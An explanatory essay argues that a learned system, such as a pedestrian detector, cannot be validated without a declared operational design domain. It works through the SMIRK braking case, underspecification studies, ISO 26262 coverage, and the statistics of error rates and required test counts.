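# Why a learned system cannot be validated without a defined operating domain

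## What validation requires of a learned system

Validating a system means checking that it does what its users need in the place where they will use it. A learned system gets its behaviour from parameters fitted to data, and its answers are right only with some probability. Many safety engineers hold that nobody can validate such a system for safe use until someone has stated the conditions in which it should work. Standards for automated vehicles call that statement the operational design domain (ODD), or operating domain for short. The argument comes from work on cars and aircraft, and since 2023 people have also applied it to general AI models.

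### A detector and its score

SMIRK is an emergency braking system for cars that exists only in a simulator. *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (Borg, Henriksson and colleagues, 2022) presents it with its safety documents, published so that other researchers could inspect and reuse them. A radar tracks objects ahead of the car. When the car is less than four seconds from hitting one, a neural network checks the latest camera image for a pedestrian. If it detects one, the system then checks for images unlike the training data and for physical absurdities, such as a flying pedestrian. If it finds neither problem, the car brakes.

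The required accuracy on pedestrians within 80 metres was 93 per cent. The internal test set held 105,588 images in that range, and the network correctly detected a pedestrian in 101,320 of them, or 96.0 per cent. It missed 173 pedestrians, and the rest of the images contained no pedestrians.

That figure shows that the network did this well on these images. Borg and colleagues go somewhat further, claiming that it meets its requirements on a simulated country road in good weather. They do not claim that it would detect pedestrians in general, and they warn against ever using SMIRK in a real vehicle.

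In *Generalizable Pedestrian Detection*, Hasan, Liao and colleagues (2020) trained detectors on one dataset of street images and tested them on another. They trained one detector, BGCNet, on the Caltech dataset, ten hours of video from a car in Los Angeles. Its miss rate, averaged over a range of false-alarm levels, was 4.1 per cent on Caltech's own test images and 41.4 per cent on CityPersons, a dataset from 27 cities in Germany and neighbouring countries. Hasan and colleagues attribute the higher miss rate to Caltech, which shows few people and little variety. When the same detector was trained on CityPersons, its miss rate was 8.8 per cent there and 10.2 per cent on Caltech. A buyer who had only the score from the training dataset's own test images could not have known whether the detector would do slightly worse or much worse elsewhere.

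### The terms, with the detector as example

A wrong answer is weaker evidence of a defect in a learned system than in an ordinary program. Wiesbrock (2026) explains in *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* that a neural network returns the most probable answer, never a certain one. A single misclassified image therefore does not show that the network is defective, and a user may be content with one error in 10,000. Testers have to judge the network on its results across many cases.

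Verification means checking that a system meets its written specification, and validation means checking that it does what is needed in its intended use. The US National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025) describes the difference as that between building the system correctly and building the right system. The SMIRK team verified the network by measuring it against the 93 per cent target. Meeting that target would not make the car safe if four seconds left too little time to stop, so the team also calculated braking distances at different speeds.

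A specification states what output is acceptable for every input in a stated set, including inputs nobody has seen. One of SMIRK's requirements is that the network shall identify pedestrians in all valid scenarios once the radar reports less than four seconds to collision. Validation also requires an oracle, the testers' term for whatever decides whether an output is right. It can be a human label, a rule or a proof checker. SMIRK uses the simulator as its oracle, since it records which pixels each pedestrian occupies. With photographs of real streets, a person has to draw a box around every pedestrian.

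The input space is everything that can reach the model. For SMIRK's camera, that means any image of 752 by 480 pixels, including snowstorms, ceilings and random noise. The operating domain is far smaller and is defined by physical conditions rather than pixel values. Borg and colleagues limited it to single-lane asphalt roads with clear markings, running through open green fields, with no other traffic and a top speed of 70 km/h. At most one pedestrian may be present, standing still or moving in a constant direction at less than 15 km/h. It is daytime, with clear weather and the sun overhead.

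A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use in a stated environment. In *A Framework for the Assurance of AI-Enabled Systems* (2025), the top claim in every assurance case begins "While operating within its defined scope". The safety case for SMIRK has 34 items, including requirements, datasets and test logs. Borg and colleagues kept SMIRK's operating domain minimal so that they could complete the case.

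### Three meanings of "unbounded"

A learned system cannot be validated if nobody has defined the range of inputs it will face. Engineers often describe this difficulty as "unbounded inputs," but that term can also mean that the inputs are infinite, or finite but extremely numerous, and neither of those prevents validation.

An operating domain can contain infinitely many inputs and still be defined precisely enough to check whether a particular input belongs to it. *Towards On-Board Implementation of ML-Based Helicopter Weight Estimator* (2026) describes a model that estimates a helicopter's weight from 14 continuous flight parameters. The developers gave each parameter a lower and an upper limit, and these 14 intervals form the boundary of the operating domain. The software must mark its output as invalid whenever the inputs fall outside that boundary.

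The number of possible digital images is finite but too large to test exhaustively. A greyscale image of 28 by 28 pixels has 784 pixels, each with 256 possible shades, so there are 256⁷⁸⁴, or about 10¹⁸⁸⁸, possible images. At the resolution of SMIRK's camera, the number of possible images has about 869,000 digits, even in greyscale.

Inputs are undelimited when nobody has specified which ones are in scope. Safety engineers use the term "open context", which *Safe AI* (Rueß and Burton, 2022) defines as an environment that nobody can specify fully enough to state the desired behaviour for every set of conditions. Public roads are the usual example.

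A large number of possible inputs is a manageable problem on its own. Someone who can draw inputs at random from a known distribution can estimate an error rate, and the number of draws needed depends on the precision wanted, not on how many inputs are possible. About 9,600 independent draws are enough to estimate the rate to within one percentage point at 95 per cent confidence. A proof can also cover infinitely many inputs at once. For example, the output of an artificial neuron that computes max(0, 2x − 1) never falls as x rises, so calculating the output at x = 0 and x = 1 is enough to prove that it stays between 0 and 1 for every x in that interval.

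Testing and proof both need a defined set of inputs before they can start, because a tester must know what to draw from and a proof must specify the interval it covers. Borg and colleagues restricted their requirement to upright pedestrians, so SMIRK's network does not violate its specification if it misses a person lying on the road, even though that miss could be fatal. More computing power cannot settle whether an image of that person belongs in the test. The finite number of images does not help either, because nearly all of the 10¹⁸⁸⁸ small images are noise, with no right answer to check. Someone has to decide which inputs to include, which *Formalizing Operational Design Domains with the Pkl Language* (2025) describes as replacing an infinite range of real-world conditions with a defined set of parameters that engineers can evaluate systematically.

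### The argument step by step

1. Validation compares a system's behaviour with a requirement.
2. A requirement applies to a set of inputs.
3. A learned model comes with examples, and examples do not state such a set.
4. Adding more examples does not create the set.
5. Someone must therefore declare it.

Step 1 is little more than a definition. Step 2 looks equally safe, and it applies to statistical requirements too. Being "right 99 per cent of the time" does not guarantee a correct output for any particular input, but the 99 per cent must still be measured over some population of inputs. *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance* (2025) ties such requirements to the joint distribution of inputs and correct outputs, Pr(x, y), and notes that engineers need a well-defined and validated operating domain from which to sample the data.

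Step 3 is more contested. The National Academies call the training examples an incomplete specification of a learned component, because nobody can collect data for every combination of inputs. Safety then depends on assuming smoothness, meaning that the right response to an input between two examples should lie between their labels. Salay and Czarnecki (2018), in *Using Machine Learning Safely in Automotive Software*, deny that a training set is an adequate substitute for a specification. The disagreement is partly about the word "specification". Even if the examples count as one, they don't establish how far from them the smoothness should extend, which step 2 requires.

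The most serious challenge to step 4 comes from the German Aerospace Center. Christensen, Köster and colleagues (2026), in *Defining Operational Conditions for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems from Data*, compute an operating domain from recorded conditions. Each recorded condition xᵢ becomes the centre of a bell-shaped function αᵢ(x), which equals 1 at that point and falls towards 0 with distance. The functions combine into a single score:

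α(x) = 1 − ∏ᵢ (1 − αᵢ(x))

A new condition x counts as inside the domain if α(x) reaches a threshold. If a sample known to lie outside the domain scores too high, the method narrows the bell-shaped functions that contribute most to its score until the score is low enough. The resulting domain can capture dependencies that experts find almost impossible to write down in advance, such as those involving the weather.

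This is an alternative to writing the whole domain by hand, but people still have to declare the domain. They choose which parameters to record, which samples count as inside or outside, and what share of valid conditions the threshold may wrongly exclude. The data shape the boundary, but the labels already contain a judgement about what belongs inside it. Step 4 therefore holds for examples on their own, but applies less fully once people label them for this purpose.

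Describing a system's job is different from describing the conditions in which the system does it. This distinction answers an objection to step 5, which is that engineers who could write everything down would write an ordinary program. According to *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (2026), engineers in most cases turn to learned models because they lack an operational domain that they can specify well. But an engineer can specify the conditions without specifying the whole job. Nobody can give pixel-level rules for what a pedestrian looks like, so Borg and colleagues left recognition to labelled examples and specified the road, the weather, the speed and the number of people.

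The objection still partly holds outside such orderly settings. The conditions on a city street are hard to list, and the National Academies warn that a system in an open world will meet novel objects even while it stays inside its operating domain. A declared domain gives testers something to test against, but it does not ensure that they have thought of everything in it.

### A strong reading and a weak one

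Step 5 leaves open which claims about a learned system need a declared operating domain, and some can be validated without one. Anyone who has SMIRK's test images can repeat the count of 101,320 detections without knowing anything about roads or weather. The result about the neuron holds for every x between 0 and 1, wherever someone uses the neuron. And if an oracle can check each answer as it arrives, as a proof checker can with a mathematical proof, users can keep the correct answers and discard the others without knowing where the questions came from.

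A list of images and an interval are also declared sets, so a defender of the strong reading can keep step 2. But a list of images is not an operating domain, because it does not describe any conditions in the world.

On the weak reading, without a defined operating domain, nobody can validate a general claim that the system is safe or correct in use. The examples above are consistent with this, since none of them shows that the detector will handle the next image from a camera on a real road. The weak reading is enough for safety engineers, because an authority that approves a braking system approves it for use on roads.

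### Where the argument comes from

Automotive and aviation safety engineers developed the argument during the 2010s. ISO 26262, the functional safety standard for road vehicles, assumes a complete specification for every software component, and Salay and Czarnecki note the same assumption in aerospace. Driver assistance then began to depend on recognising people and objects, for which no complete specification existed. *On the validation of complex systems operating in open contexts* (2019) named this difficulty the validation challenge. In *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems*, Khlaaf (2023) extended the reasoning to general AI models, whose risks she considers intractable to evaluate without a defined operating envelope.

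The problem is milder for traditional software. A payroll program also accepts more inputs than anyone could test, but each of its parts normally has a written functional specification, and testers can read the code. If the code treats all salaries below some limit alike, testing one gives good evidence about the others. Testers can also measure how much of the source code their tests execute. *Specification and Validation of Autonomous Driving Systems* (2021) finds no clear equivalent of this measure for driving systems. Several research groups have proposed counting the neurons that a test activates. Wiesbrock accepts that such counts can point to systematic errors but does not accept that they address validity.

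When a conventional program fails a test, a programmer can usually find the faulty line and correct it, but a neural network has no such line. According to Rueß and Burton, traditional safety engineering also relied on well-defined operating contexts and a human operator who could take over when something went wrong. With SMIRK, the driver can compensate for only some errors. A driver can still brake for a pedestrian the network misses but, according to Borg and colleagues, would have no chance to counteract the car if it braked when it should not.

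## Why a training set is not a specification

Salay and Czarnecki argue that a training set cannot replace a specification, because a training set lists finitely many cases while a specification constrains a potentially infinite set of them. To assure safety, engineers have to trace each hazard to a requirement, and each requirement to behaviour that prevents the hazard. They cannot use a training set to do this for the cases it leaves out, since nothing guarantees that its examples represent those cases.

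During training, the algorithm compares the model's outputs with the labels many thousands of times and adjusts the parameters until the two agree. Salay and Czarnecki therefore call the finished model "correct by construction" for its training set, up to the limits of the model and the algorithm. Because training produces this agreement, the agreement is not independent evidence that the model is correct. Training also relies on random search, so it may not reach full agreement, and Rueß and Burton note that a network may answer wrongly even on inputs from its own training set.

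Kuwajima, Yasuoka and Nakae (2019), in *Engineering problems in machine learning systems*, cite evidence that deep networks can also easily fit training data with randomly assigned labels. A network could match every label in such a set without learning anything that applies to another image.

### What the missing specification costs

ISO 26262, the road-vehicle standard, requires 83 software methods, among them code inspection and tests derived from requirements. Salay and Czarnecki estimated how much of its verification and testing survives when engineers have no specification. The standard grades safety requirements by risk, from level A (lowest) to level D (highest), and recommends methods for each level. For each level a they calculated a score:

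S(a) = Σₘ C(m) · R(m, a) / Σₘ R(m, a)

R(m, a) is 1 if the standard recommends method m at level a and 2 if it highly recommends m. C(m) is 1 if engineers can still use the method and 0 otherwise. If a level has two recommended methods and one highly recommended method, and only the highly recommended one is still usable, the score is 2/4, or 0.50. Salay and Czarnecki averaged the scores over the four levels.

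| Condition | Verification | Testing |
|---|---|---|
| No specification, but people can interpret the implementation | 0.50 | 0.52 |
| A specification, but people cannot interpret the implementation | 0.26 | 0.97 |

About half the weighted methods remain usable without a specification, even if engineers can read and understand the implementation. If there is a specification but the implementation is unreadable, testing is barely affected, because a tester needs to know only the input and the acceptable output. Verification is affected more, because many of its methods require someone to read the code.

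A neural network that recognises pedestrians usually has neither a full specification nor a readable implementation. Salay and Czarnecki give no score for that combination, but a method has to work under both conditions, so their figures imply scores of at most 0.26 for verification and 0.52 for testing.

These numbers measure how well a standard written for ordinary programs fits a learned component, not how many faults each method would find, so losing half the weight need not mean losing half the safety. The result also depends on how one counts. An earlier analysis of the same standard, cited in *Practical Solutions for Machine Learning Safety in Autonomous Vehicles* (Mohseni, Pitale and colleagues, 2020), found that about 40 per cent of the methods do not apply to machine learning.

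### Why nobody can fully specify a pedestrian

Salay and Czarnecki recommend that engineers write an ordinary program wherever they can specify a safety requirement completely. One such requirement is "detect obstacles within 10 metres", which radar or laser sensors with suitable signal processing can do. The requirement "detect all pedestrians within 10 metres" cannot be specified completely, because it is unclear which conditions make something a pedestrian.

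A complete definition of a pedestrian would consist of conditions that every pedestrian meets and nothing else does. Salay and Czarnecki propose that an object is a pedestrian if it has two legs, two arms, a torso and a head, properly connected, and is standing. This sufficient condition leaves out someone in a wheelchair, someone with one arm and someone whose head is hidden behind another object. They also propose a necessary condition, that a pedestrian is less than 8 feet (2.4 metres) tall, but dogs and litter bins meet it too. Salay and Czarnecki claim only that each condition holds with high likelihood. A mannequin in a shop window, for example, meets the sufficient condition but is not a pedestrian.

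Adding detail does not complete the definition. To check the first condition, a program must find a leg in an array of pixels, and "leg" is as hard to define as "pedestrian". Salay and Czarnecki call this the grounding problem. They suggest that a wire-frame model of the body could serve as a specification that people and programs can use, but the best-known such models still learn partly from examples.

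They also cite psychological evidence that rules only partly capture human categories, and that people need examples as well. So labelled images of pedestrians contain information that no written definition could replace, even though the images do not show how far that information applies.

### Intended and specified function

*Mind the Gaps* (Burton, Habli and colleagues, 2019) uses "semantic gap" to mean the difference between what people intend a system to do and what its specification states. It traces the gap to the complexity and unpredictability of both the system and its surroundings, and to the transfer of decisions from people to machines. A human driver uses common sense to fill in unstated intentions, but when a machine replaces the driver, someone has to write those intentions down.

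*Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues, 2021) gives an example of how engineers try to turn a requirement for a component into one for its model. When the car is 50 metres from a crossing, the component must identify pedestrians on or close to the crossing in their correct position. For the model, this becomes a requirement that no box it draws around a pedestrian may be more than 10 per cent larger in any dimension than the smallest box that would contain the whole person.

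A program can check that rule against labelled images, which is useful. But a detector that draws no boxes also satisfies it, so the engineers need further requirements for missed pedestrians. The rule also does not define who counts as a pedestrian, so the labellers decide that.

Machine learning lets developers train a model on examples of behaviour that they cannot describe, so they don't have to write the specification before they build the system. Burton and colleagues argue that developers must instead show afterwards that the learned behaviour matches the intention. This is harder because a model's outputs can change sharply between inputs that look the same to a human. Burton and colleagues describe a network that gives a pedestrian an 83 per cent probability of being a person in one video frame. In the next frame, which looks the same to a human, it gives the pedestrian a 26 per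 cent probability of being a person and a 67 per cent probability of being a road sign.

Rueß and Burton attribute the semantic gap to the task and its surroundings, whatever technique the developers choose, so a hand-written driving program would have one too. But without a specification for comparison, nobody can measure how far a learned component's behavior is from what was intended.

Automated vehicles on public roads still show the gap. *Toward Fully Autonomous Driving* (2026) lists US cases in which vehicles got stuck in fresh concrete, hit a pedestrian in a complex situation or failed to clear the way for emergency vehicles. Developers usually respond by adding a function, such as one that recognises sirens and the direction they come from. Each addition deals with one known gap and makes the vehicle more complex, but the range of rare situations remains open-ended.

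Burton and colleagues describe the opposite remedy, which is to restrict where the vehicle operates. A motorway system can be limited to certain stretches and weather conditions, with no overtaking. A driverless city vehicle can stay inside an area for which its makers have detailed maps and validation data. Both restrictions narrow the gap, but the vehicle then does less than its makers originally intended.

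### Inputs without a right answer

A trained network returns an output for every image of the right size, so it is a total function F: I → O, where I is the set of all possible inputs and O is the set of outputs. The function that gives the correct answer is only partial, because some inputs have no correct answer.

A pedestrian detector will return an answer for random noise, although there is no scene to compare that answer with. The developers could agree that the right answer is "no pedestrian", but this might be dangerous in a car, since noise can mean that the camera has failed, and a fault signal would be safer. They have to base the choice on what the system is for, because a collection of ordinary street photographs does not specify what the detector should do with noise.

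Even when an image clearly shows a person on a poster, the correct label depends on what the system is for. A braking system should not stop for an advertisement, so its labellers should write "no pedestrian". Software that finds people in photographs so that an editor can blur them may need the label "person" for the same image. If a life-size poster fills the frame, the image may be identical to one of a living person, and the correct label then depends on facts about the scene that the image does not contain.

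New kinds of road user can appear after a system is in use. *Deep Learning Safety Concerns in Automated Driving Perception* (Abrecht, Hirsch and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of electric scooters, which nobody had foreseen. Many datasets have no examples of scooter riders, and a detector would generally classify a rider as a pedestrian. This may be good enough for a system that only has to brake for people, but it may be a serious error for one that predicts where people will be in two seconds, because a scooter moves much faster than someone on foot.

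Salay and Czarnecki's formal notation has a place for such decisions. They write a specification as a precondition, which an input may or may not meet, and a postcondition on the output:

for every input I: if pre(I) holds, then post(I, F(I)) must hold

If an input fails the precondition, the specification does not constrain the output. Their example of a pedestrian classifier has a precondition that is always true, so the classifier must answer yes or no for every image, including noise. A team could instead require that the image come from a working, forward-facing camera on a public road in daylight. That precondition is a small operating domain. It excludes noise from a broken camera but not the poster, so the team still has to state the right answer for the poster in the postcondition.

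Developers can also add images of noise and posters to the training set and label them however they choose. The labels record their decisions about those images, but do not settle what they would want for a reflection in a shop window or a cardboard figure carried across the road. The labels give the partial function's values at certain points, but do not show where its domain ends.

### Equal test scores, different models

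Even if every input had a right answer, the training examples would not determine what the model does with other inputs. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2022) defines a procedure for training and validating a model as underspecified when it can return many distinct models with equally strong test performance.

"Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning" uses a textbook model of an epidemic to show how the same data can fit models that make different predictions. Each infected person passes the disease to β others per day at the start and stays infectious for D days on average. In the early phase, the number of infected people grows in proportion to e^((β − 1/D)t), where t is the time in days, so early case counts reveal only the difference β − 1/D. This difference is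 0.2 both when β = 0.3 and D = 10 and when β = 0.7 and D = 2, so both versions fit the early counts equally well. If the epidemic runs its course, the first version predicts that about 94 per cent of the population will catch the disease, and the second about 51 per cent.

Image classifiers behave similarly. For the first version of the paper (2020), the team trained 50 copies of ResNet-50, a standard network of the time, on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. The copies differed only in the random seed, which determines the chance elements of training. They averaged 75.9 per cent accuracy on ordinary test photographs, with a standard deviation of 0.1 percentage points, and 19.7 per cent on heavily pixelated ones, with a standard deviation of 2.4 points. Scores one standard deviation either side of the average would be 0.2 points apart on the ordinary photographs and 4.8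 points apart on the pixelated ones.

The copies differed much less on some of the other stress tests. The team also tested 30 copies of BiT, a larger network trained on far more data. These were more accurate, but they too differed more on some stress tests than on the ordinary photographs.

In a comparison of networks that detect diabetic eye disease in photographs of the retina, networks with similar scores on the ordinary test set performed differently on photographs from a type of camera absent from the training data. The evidence was weaker for networks that classify skin conditions, because the test sets for individual skin types were smaller and some of the differences could be sampling noise.

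These networks are now old, and we can learn little about current ones from their accuracy. The experiments remain useful because all 50 copies had the same training examples and nearly the same test score, so a developer could not choose a copy based on either. The copies may well be interchangeable for users who never submit heavily pixelated photographs, arguably the great majority, but not for the maker of a cheap security camera. A developer cannot tell from the training set which kind of customer the network is for.

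Later work studies how to measure these differences. *Accounting for Underspecification in Statistical Claims of Model Superiority* (2025) examines claims, often made in medical imaging, that one model beats another. If two training runs of the same model can differ significantly, a new model's small lead may come from its random seed. The paper adds this variation to the statistical comparison and shows by simulation that researchers then need stronger evidence to claim an improvement. *Certifying Interventional Agreement Among Observationally Equivalent Causal Models* (2026) formally defines the smallest stress test that can distinguish between two candidate models.

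Stress tests require someone to decide which patient subgroups, data sources or input changes matter for the intended use. *On Aligning Prediction Models with Clinical Experiential Learning* (2025), a study of prostate cancer prediction, summarises the common types of test. Testers can compare subgroups of patients, try data from a different source, or change one feature of an input and see whether the output changes as it should.

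A model can give consistent answers even when its instructions have a gap. *Underspecification does not imply Incoherence* (2026) tested this with language models that write programs from incomplete task descriptions. Each model wrote ten programs per task. On MBPP, a set of short Python exercises, between 50.3 and 73.0 per cent of the incomplete tasks produced ten programs that behaved alike, depending on the model and the version of the benchmark. These programs all followed one reading of the description, with no sign that it allowed others. Often that reading was not the one the task's author intended. Examples can make up for part of a missing specification. On two other benchmarks, whose descriptions include sample inputs and outputs, the models missed the intended reading less often, but it still happened.

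### Specified test data as the requirement

Kuwajima and colleagues, who work in the car industry, accept that learned models lack a requirements specification and propose to build one from test data. Developers usually divide one dataset into training and test examples without knowing how closely either part resembles the data the system will receive in use. Under their proposal, the developer and the customer would first agree on the test data as a requirement, and the developer would then design the training data to meet it.

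Their example specifies the share of test data for each combination of time and weather, and the performance that the model must reach there.

| Condition | Share of test data | Pedestrians classified correctly | Vehicles classified correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine, day | 40% | 90% | 80% |
| Fine, night | 30% | 85% | 85% |
| Rainy, day | 20% | 90% | 80% |
| Rainy, night | 10% | 85% | 85% |

Suppose a table sets the percentage of pedestrians that a model must classify correctly on fine days, fine nights, rainy days and rainy nights. The table specifies much more than a set of examples does, because a customer can object to it before anyone trains a model, and a tester can check each row. If pedestrians are equally common in all four conditions and the requirements average 88 per cent, a model could meet that average by getting 98 per cent right in each of the first three conditions and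 only 58 per cent on rainy nights, far below the requirement in the last row.

Labelled data can therefore serve as a requirement if someone has specified the data. The specification is in the first two columns, which describe the world. Without them, the images would again be a finite list, and a tester could not tell whether a missing snowstorm was an oversight or a deliberate exclusion. Kuwajima and colleagues state that engineers have to assume an operating environment to specify the test data, and acknowledge that no organised method exists for describing one. They mention a catalogue of 1,469 computer vision hazards as a possible starting point. Combining even a few such hazards soon produces more cases than anyone can collect.

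The data may also not record the conditions that matter. Hawkins and colleagues mention models that predict whether COVID-19 patients in intensive care will die. These predictions are highly sensitive to each hospital's criteria for admitting patients to intensive care, which vary with demand and capacity. Records from a hospital that admits only its sickest patients to intensive care may look complete and still be the wrong test data for a hospital with beds to spare, so someone has to state which admission policy the data should represent.

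### Rules that cover part of the task

Salay and Czarnecki combine requirements on the data with a second remedy, partial specification. Engineers who cannot specify a task completely can often specify part of it, as a constraint that every pair of input and output must satisfy, including pairs that nobody has seen. They can then make some of the checks that a training set cannot support.

For example, a monitor can use the height condition to flag an error without knowing the right answer, as when the detector reports a pedestrian but another sensor measures the object at 3 metres. The car can also use the condition as a cautious fallback, treating anything shorter than 8 feet as a pedestrian when the detector is unsure. For collision avoidance, engineers may be able to replace the requirement with a stricter one that they can specify fully, such as avoiding all obstacles. They would then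 program the safety function in the ordinary way and leave only comfort and efficiency to the learned component. This fails if the car has to choose between two obstacles and one of them is a person.

Other partial specifications state which changes to an input should not affect the output. If g is such a change, the requirement is F(g(I)) = F(I) for every input I. For example, a model that recognizes a pedestrian should still do so when the image moves one pixel to the right, or when snow begins to fall. Engineers can use these rules to generate new test images from old ones, to constrain training or to check the finished model, although proving that a large network satisfies them is a separate problem.

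The rule about moving the image is too strong if taken literally. SMIRK's camera images are 752 pixels wide, so if the software fills the space on the left with black, 752 one-pixel moves to the right turn every image completely black. The rule requires each move to leave the answer unchanged, so a detector that satisfied it would have to give the same answer to every image. The snow rule is also too strong, because enough snow hides the pedestrian. Both rules become sensible with limits. For example, the first could apply only to images in which most of the person remains visible, and the second only to snowfall below a certain rate, which is a condition of the operating domain.

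In their amended version of the standard, Salay and Czarnecki ask engineers to write the strongest partial specification they can and a separate specification of the data. The data must cover the inputs the component is meant to handle, with more examples where errors would be more dangerous. Engineers cannot check coverage or danger without knowing where the system will operate, so the partial specification does not replace knowing the conditions of use.

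That description does not have to include every detail. Abrecht and colleagues would use a coarse one to decide where and when to record data, and rely on varied real-world recordings to capture the details nobody can list. For example, a team might specify "wet road at night" and rely on the recordings to capture the reflections.

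## Why a measured error rate holds only for a stated population of inputs

If a team tests its detector on recordings of wet roads at night and it is wrong on 2 per cent of the images, that figure estimates the detector's average error rate for the mix of roads, rain and traffic in those recordings. The rate may be higher or lower in the next town.

Statisticians define the error rate as an expectation, meaning an average in which each case counts in proportion to its probability:

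R = Σₓ P(x) · L(x)

Here x ranges over the possible inputs, P(x) is the probability that the next input is x, and L(x) is 1 if the system answers x wrongly and 0 if it answers correctly. The model and the oracle together determine L. P depends on where and how people use the system, so the error rate R can change when they use it somewhere else, even if the model stays the same.

Unless P is specified, a system's error rate could take almost any value. Suppose a system receives only two inputs, and answers the first correctly and the second wrongly. If the second makes up 30 per cent of use, the error rate is 30 per cent, and changing that proportion can produce any rate from 0 to 100 per cent. Hasan and colleagues measured two very different miss rates for one pedestrian detector, and both are correct because each applies to a different P.

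In *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance*, Dong, Huang and colleagues (2021) use this average as their measure of a classifier's reliability. They call it the probability of misclassification per random input, where "random" means drawn according to how people will operate the system. They consider reliability user-centred because it depends on what users do with the software.

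### Two testers and one classifier

Wiesbrock's example of the problem is a program that sorts pictures of cats and dogs. Its supplier wants to sell it in Germany and guarantees that it will be right 90 per cent of the time. The program recognises 95 per cent of cats and 85 per cent of dogs. The customer hires two experienced testers, and each chooses 1,000 pictures.

| Set of pictures | Dogs | Cats | Correct answers |
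|---|---|---|---|
| One tester's choice | 100 | 900 | 94% |
| The other tester's choice | 900 | 100 | 86% |
| The mix found in Germany | 429 | 571 | 90.7% |

Both testers counted correctly, but one would accept the program and the other would reject it. If d is the fraction of pictures that show dogs, the accuracy is 95 − 10d per cent, so the guarantee holds when dogs make up no more than half of the pictures. Germany has about three dogs for every four cats, and on pictures in that ratio the program meets the guarantee by a small margin.

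The testers could have corrected their results by weighting each animal's score by its share in Germany: 3/7 × 85 + 4/7 × 95 = 90.7. Wiesbrock recommends this for test results that a developer already has, but warns that it changes their statistical significance. For example, the tester with 900 cats has only 100 dogs, so the corrected figure has a margin of error of about 3.1 percentage points at 95 per cent confidence. A random sample of 1,000 German pictures would have a margin of 1.8 points, and a random sample of about 335 would have the same margin as the tester's 1,000 pictures.

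Testers of conventional software often choose cases that cover combinations of features evenly. Wiesbrock argues that this misleads when the result is a percentage, because an even selection would have as many short-snouted cats as long-snouted ones, whatever their proportions in the country. Wiesbrock's method instead assigns a probability to each kind of situation in the operating domain.

A limit on the average error rate can be the wrong requirement even when the average is taken over the right population. Wiesbrock imagines a system that is allowed to miss at most one in 100 million people on a railway track. It misses light-skinned people with probability 10⁻¹⁰ and dark-skinned people with probability 2 × 10⁻⁸. If the two groups are equally common, the average is about 10⁻⁸ and the system roughly meets the limit, although it misses dark-skinned people 200 times as often. Wiesbrock therefore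 wants the limit to apply to each group separately. Someone has to decide which groups need their own limit, because the test results don't determine this.

### Inputs that no test reached

Weighting helps only if the testers have tried some inputs of every kind. A tester who photographed no dogs would measure 95 per cent and have no results on dogs with which to correct that figure.

Let ε be the untested share, the fraction of real use that falls on kinds of input from which no test case was drawn. Let e be the error rate on the tested kinds, weighted as they occur in use, and u the unknown error rate on the others. The law of total probability gives

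R = (1 − ε)e + εu

Since u must lie between 0 and 1, the overall error rate lies in this range:

(1 − ε)e ≤ R ≤ (1 − ε)e + ε

If the measured error rate e is 1 per cent, and a share ε = 5 per cent of the inputs in use are of kinds missing from the tests, the error rate in use is between 0.95 and 5.95 per cent. A million further tests of the same kinds would measure e more precisely but leave the range 5 percentage points wide. Even if the developers cut e to 0.1 per cent, the range would only move down, to between 0.095 and 5.095 per cent. They can narrow it only by testing the missing kinds or finding other evidence about them.

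The upper end assumes that the system fails on every untested input, which is usually too pessimistic because many untested inputs resemble tested ones. If the developers could show that u is at most 20 per cent, the upper end would fall to 1.95 per cent, but their existing tests cannot establish that bound on u. Hasan and colleagues found a tenfold difference between two collections of ordinary street images, so a guess about u can be badly wrong.

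A team with a declared domain can list its conditions, estimate how often each occurs and add up the frequencies of those it has not tested. Without a declared domain, the team has no such list, so nothing bounds ε and the range runs from 0 to 100 per cent. Adler and Klaes (2022), in *Assurance Cases as Foundation Stone for Auditing AI-enabled and Autonomous Systems*, describe mobile robots in open work yards, among cyclists and many other moving objects. If the safety engineers are unaware of some type of moving object, the robots may not evade it properly, and the engineers can hardly estimate how often it will turn up.

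Once the system, or at least its sensors, is in use, however, logged inputs can put a limit on ε, the share of inputs that belong to untested kinds. If 3,000 inputs chosen at random from last month's use all belong to tested kinds, then ε was below about 0.1 per cent for that month, at 95 per cent confidence. *The Population Frequencies of Species and the Estimation of Population Parameters* (Good, 1953) develops an idea of Alan Turing's for cases in which new kinds keep appearing. The probability that the next observation is of a new kind is roughly the share of the sample made up of kinds seen exactly once. If 200 of 10,000 logged inputs are each the only one of their kind, about 2 per cent of further inputs will be of new kinds.

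Someone still has to decide what counts as a kind. The estimate applies only to the stream of inputs that was sampled, such as images from a robot's camera or people's requests to a language model. A robot's summer log does not limit the share of unfamiliar objects it will see in winter. An authority also usually has to approve a system before anyone has used it, when the developer cannot yet draw such a sample.

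### How many tests a small failure rate needs

Safety requirements often demand failure rates far below 1 per cent. Suppose a system fails each test with probability p and the tests are independent of one another. The probability that it passes n tests in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. To claim with 95 per cent confidence that the failure probability is below p, testers need a run long enough that a system with failure probability p would complete it at most 5 per cent of the time:

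(1 − p)ⁿ ≤ 0.05, so n ≥ ln 0.05 / ln(1 − p) ≈ 3/p

The approximation works because ln 0.05 is close to −3 and, for small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p.

| Limit to demonstrate | Tests needed without a failure |
|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 299 |
| 10⁻⁴ per use | about 30,000 |
| 10⁻⁹ per hour | about 3 billion hours, or 342,000 years |

These are minimum figures, since testers need a longer run if the system fails even once. Even a system whose true failure probability is half the limit has only a 22 per cent chance of passing all 30,000 tests. Wiesbrock gives a formula for a fairer plan, which limits both the risk of rejecting a system at half the limit and the risk of accepting one at the limit. With each risk set at 5 per cent and a limit of 10⁻⁴, this plan requires about 315,000 tests.

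For many classifiers, 30,000 tests would be more than enough to show that they miss the strictest target in the functional safety standards. Adler and Klaes compare that target, 10⁻⁴ to 10⁻⁵ failures per demand, with common classification models, which at the time were generally wrong with a probability of 10⁻¹ to 10⁻³. A classifier at the better end of that range would make about 30 mistakes in 30,000 tests. Adler and Klaes add that the standards apply these numerical targets only to random hardware faults. The standards class every software fault as systematic, so an engineer who follows them does not have to demonstrate such a probability for the software.

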